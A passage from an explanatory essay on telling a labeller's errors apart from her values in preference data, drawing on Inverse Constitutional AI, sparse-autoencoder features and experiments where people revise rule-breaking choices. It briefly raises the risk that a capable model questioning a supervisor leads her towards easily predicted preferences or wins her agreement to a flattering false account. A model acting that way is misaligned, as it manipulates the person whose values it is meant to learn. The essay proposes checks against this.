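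A student that stops copying the labeller's preference for length will predict her labels less well, so better predictions of new choices don't show that anyone has corrected an error. The gains that Wojtowicz and colleagues report therefore probably come from learning which features drove people's choices, and may be weak evidence of which features people would want to drive them.

### Turning labels into principles

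A supervisor who has already labelled thousands of pairs may prefer to review a short list of the patterns in her labels. People can sometimes recognise a policy they could not have described, so she may express more of her preferences by responding to the list than by writing them down from scratch.

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, extract the list in five steps:

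1. A language model reads each pair with its label and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. An algorithm groups similar principles.
3. It keeps one principle from each group at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and the researchers count how often the result matches the label.
5. They discard principles that don't help or that rarely apply, and keep the best few.

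The list is tested by giving it to a language model and counting how many labels the model reproduces on new pairs. On ordinary human preferences, the list made little difference, because the model already agreed with most people. In a more revealing test, every label was reversed, so that the "supervisor" always wanted the unpopular reply. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels without a list, and with 66% when given principles extracted from just 65 pairs. In a larger test, the figures were 34% and 61%.

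A short list can therefore move a model far from its prior. But reversing all of GPT-4o's original answers would have matched about 73% of the labels in the smaller test and 66% in the larger one, so the lists did not fully capture even this simple kind of disagreement.

The same method can expose biases. The principle "choose the overly lengthy reply" matched 57.1% of the labels it applied to in one large dataset and 57.7% in another, though few annotators would have named that as their aim. Findeis and colleagues warn that different lists of principles may explain the same labels equally well, and that a good fit does not show that annotators used those principles. "Prefer thorough replies" and "prefer long replies" might reproduce a labeller's choices about equally well, but she would probably endorse only the first.

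*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) starts from the differences between replies instead of proposed reasons. A small network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to describe how two replies differ using about four of 32 features. A language model then puts each feature into words, and a regression estimates how that feature affects people's choices, holding the difference in length constant. Across seven datasets, these features achieved on average 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing.

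The features show how much preferences differ between datasets. In LMArena, where members of the public vote on chatbot replies, refusing a request lowered a reply's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In one of Anthropic's datasets, engaging with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14 points. The researchers relabelled the harmful LMArena examples, which greatly improved a model's score on a safety test. That may well have been right, but they did not ask the voters whether they regarded their choices as mistakes.

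Movva and colleagues checked the features against explanations that annotators had already written for 5,000 choices. A language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair the annotator chose between, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. Three outside researchers found all 47 of the features they reviewed understandable and 41 of them helpful. These results are encouraging, but the annotators were not asked about the features themselves, and they might have rejected some of the ones that best predicted their choices.

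Replacing the labels with a list of principles is also risky, because choosing replies by stated criteria loses whatever the criteria leave out. Instead, the student could use the list to decide what to ask the labeller. If the list includes "prefers replies that resemble hospital leaflets", the labeller can look at a few of the choices it was inferred from and decide whether they were mistakes.

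### Letting people correct their own choices

*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) tested what people do when they see that their choices break a rule they accepted. The 110 participants, mostly students, first considered rules for choosing between gambles. One rule was that someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A when only A and B are available. Another, transitivity, was that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Participants decided whether to let each rule make a choice for them, which could affect how much money they received.

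They accepted the rules about 85% of the time. To check that they weren't simply agreeing with everything, the researchers mixed in rules that prescribed the opposite, such as preferring C to A in the transitivity example. People accepted these only 11% of the time.

Next, participants chose between gambles that had led people in earlier studies to break the rules. Those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. They then saw each conflict on a screen and could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was:

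| What people did | Conflicts with the sensible rules (468) | Conflicts with the opposite rules (124) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict in place | 37% | 33% |
| Made some other change | 3% | 11% |

Asking people to resolve conflicts between their choices and the rules they accept gives the most direct evidence for separating lapses from values. Someone who changes her choice treats it as a lapse, while someone who drops the rule treats the choice as the better guide to what she wants. The researchers don't need to know the right answer, because she provides the rule and decides whether to keep it. Repeating a question can show that two answers conflict, but not which one she would keep.

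They do need to assume that the later decision is closer to what the person wants, because she made it with more information. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann consider unavoidable. It is fairly modest, because the student trusts her later judgment without assuming what that judgment will be.

People changed their choices in 78% of conflicts with the rule about removing option C and 66% of conflicts with transitivity, but in only 29% of conflicts with the most popular rule, which was to prefer a gamble that offers better chances of winning larger amounts. They may not have seen why their choices broke that rule.

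A larger online experiment gives more reason for caution. It tested the rule that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble should not change which one a person prefers. People changed their choices to fit this rule in 31% of conflicts, and changed them to fit the opposite rule in 31% as well. Inattention may explain part of this, but these participants' revisions were not evidence that the rule reflected their values.

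Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data and ran a new preregistered experiment with 451 people on the rule about removing an option. They confirmed that people want to follow the rules, but found evidence that people regard violations as mistakes only for that rule and transitivity. They suggest that people may not recognise violations of the more complicated rules even when someone points them out.

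Herweg, Hippel and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), using a different version of the experiment. They removed the opposite rules, which might have made the sensible ones look better by contrast, and called the remaining rules "choice assistants". They also displayed the gambles in a way that could reveal reasons to break a rule. In one pair, the better gamble paid €9 slightly more often, but anyone who took it had a 20% chance of winning nothing and learning that the other would have paid €30. Someone might knowingly take the worse gamble to avoid that regret. People could also revise all their choices, including those that broke no rule.

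About 70% of the cases that Herweg and colleagues could clearly classify were intentional, meaning that the person broke a rule, kept breaking it after the review and ended up rejecting it. The other 30% were mistakes that people corrected. Much of the difference from Nielsen and Rehbeck's earlier study comes from whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck examined only people who had accepted a rule at the start. When Herweg and colleagues did the same, the intentional share fell from 73% to 43% for transitivity and by about 30 points for the other rules.

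The student should therefore find out whether the labeller accepts a principle before it treats her departures from it as mistakes. If she agrees that padding should not affect her choices, her choices of padded replies are good candidates for revision. But if she has never accepted a rule that candour always comes first, her choices of comforting replies do not conflict with anything she believes, and the student has no reason to ask her to correct them.

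The stronger model should also save its questions for conflicts that matter. In a version of the experiment where it cost $1 to make one's own choice instead of using a rule, people left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity to revise and 65% at the last. They had more conflicts to review in that version, and Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect fatigue. A labeller who stops correcting her choices may therefore be tired rather than satisfied with them.

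### Whether the answer existed before the question

Questioning can create the preference it appears to uncover. The labeller may never have thought about whether the day of a diagnosis matters until the student asks, and she may then stick to her answer. A capable student could also unintentionally lead her towards preferences that are easy to predict.

Li and colleagues looked for such an effect by comparing people whom GPT-4 had questioned with people who had only written a description. The two groups said yes to similar proportions of the test cases. This rules out a large shift in one direction, but some people could have moved towards yes and others towards no. Writing a description might also have changed people's views, and nobody recorded their answers beforehand.

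The labeller may also accept a plausible but false account of herself. Most of Wu's participants defended responses they had rejected, so agreement with a well-written profile is weak evidence that the profile is accurate. If the student tells her that she favours replies which "meet patients where they are", she may agree because the phrase is a pleasant description of a good clinician.

One check is to include false accounts without telling the supervisor which they are. Alongside the principle it extracted from her labels, the student could show her one extracted from another labeller's choices and one it made up, all equally well written. If labellers accept 80% of accurate accounts and 20% of false ones, her acceptance multiplies the odds that an account is accurate by four. If they accept 60% of both, her acceptance is no evidence of accuracy. The false accounts have to be plausible,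 because anyone can reject an absurd one. The opposite rules in the gambling experiment were deliberately unappealing, so the low acceptance rate there doesn't show that people can spot a reasonable rule that isn't theirs.

To test whether the supervisor's answer outlasts the conversation, the student could return a month later with new pairs and not mention the principle. If she has gone back to her old pattern, she may have agreed just to please the interviewer, or she may still hold the principle but keep failing to apply it. The student should show her the conflict again before deciding which is true. If the change has lasted, the interview may have clarified a view she already held or created a new one.

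To separate those possibilities, an experimenter could randomly assign labellers to hear equally good arguments for opposite principles. If each group adopts the principle it heard and still follows it a month later, the interview probably created the preference. If both groups keep much the same views as before, the arguments had little effect. Nielsen and Rehbeck describe a 1974 experiment in which Slovic and the psychologist Amos Tversky gave people arguments for and against their choices, and few revised them. According to Herweg and colleagues, the experiment had only 29 participants and used hypothetical choices. It still suggests that people do not always yield to a good argument.

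The student can also test an account on cases that nobody discussed. Suppose the labeller agrees that she puts comfort first on the day of a diagnosis. Most of her examples involved frightened patients, so she might really be responding to fear. Two new kinds of patient would separate these accounts:

| New patient | Her choice if the day matters | Her choice if fear matters |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, on the day of diagnosis | Comforting reply | Candid reply |
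| Frightened, a month later | Candid reply | Comforting reply |

The student should record its predictions before she sees the replies and should not remind her what she agreed to. Even then, she may remember the interview and choose accordingly. The best test cases are therefore pairs she labelled before the interview and that the student set aside unread. The replies in each pair should be equal in length and concern diseases she understands, so that her known errors don't obscure the result. If the account predicts those earlier labels better than rival accounts do, it describes a pattern that existed before the interview. Her endorsement then shows that she wants the pattern to continue, which the labels could not show.
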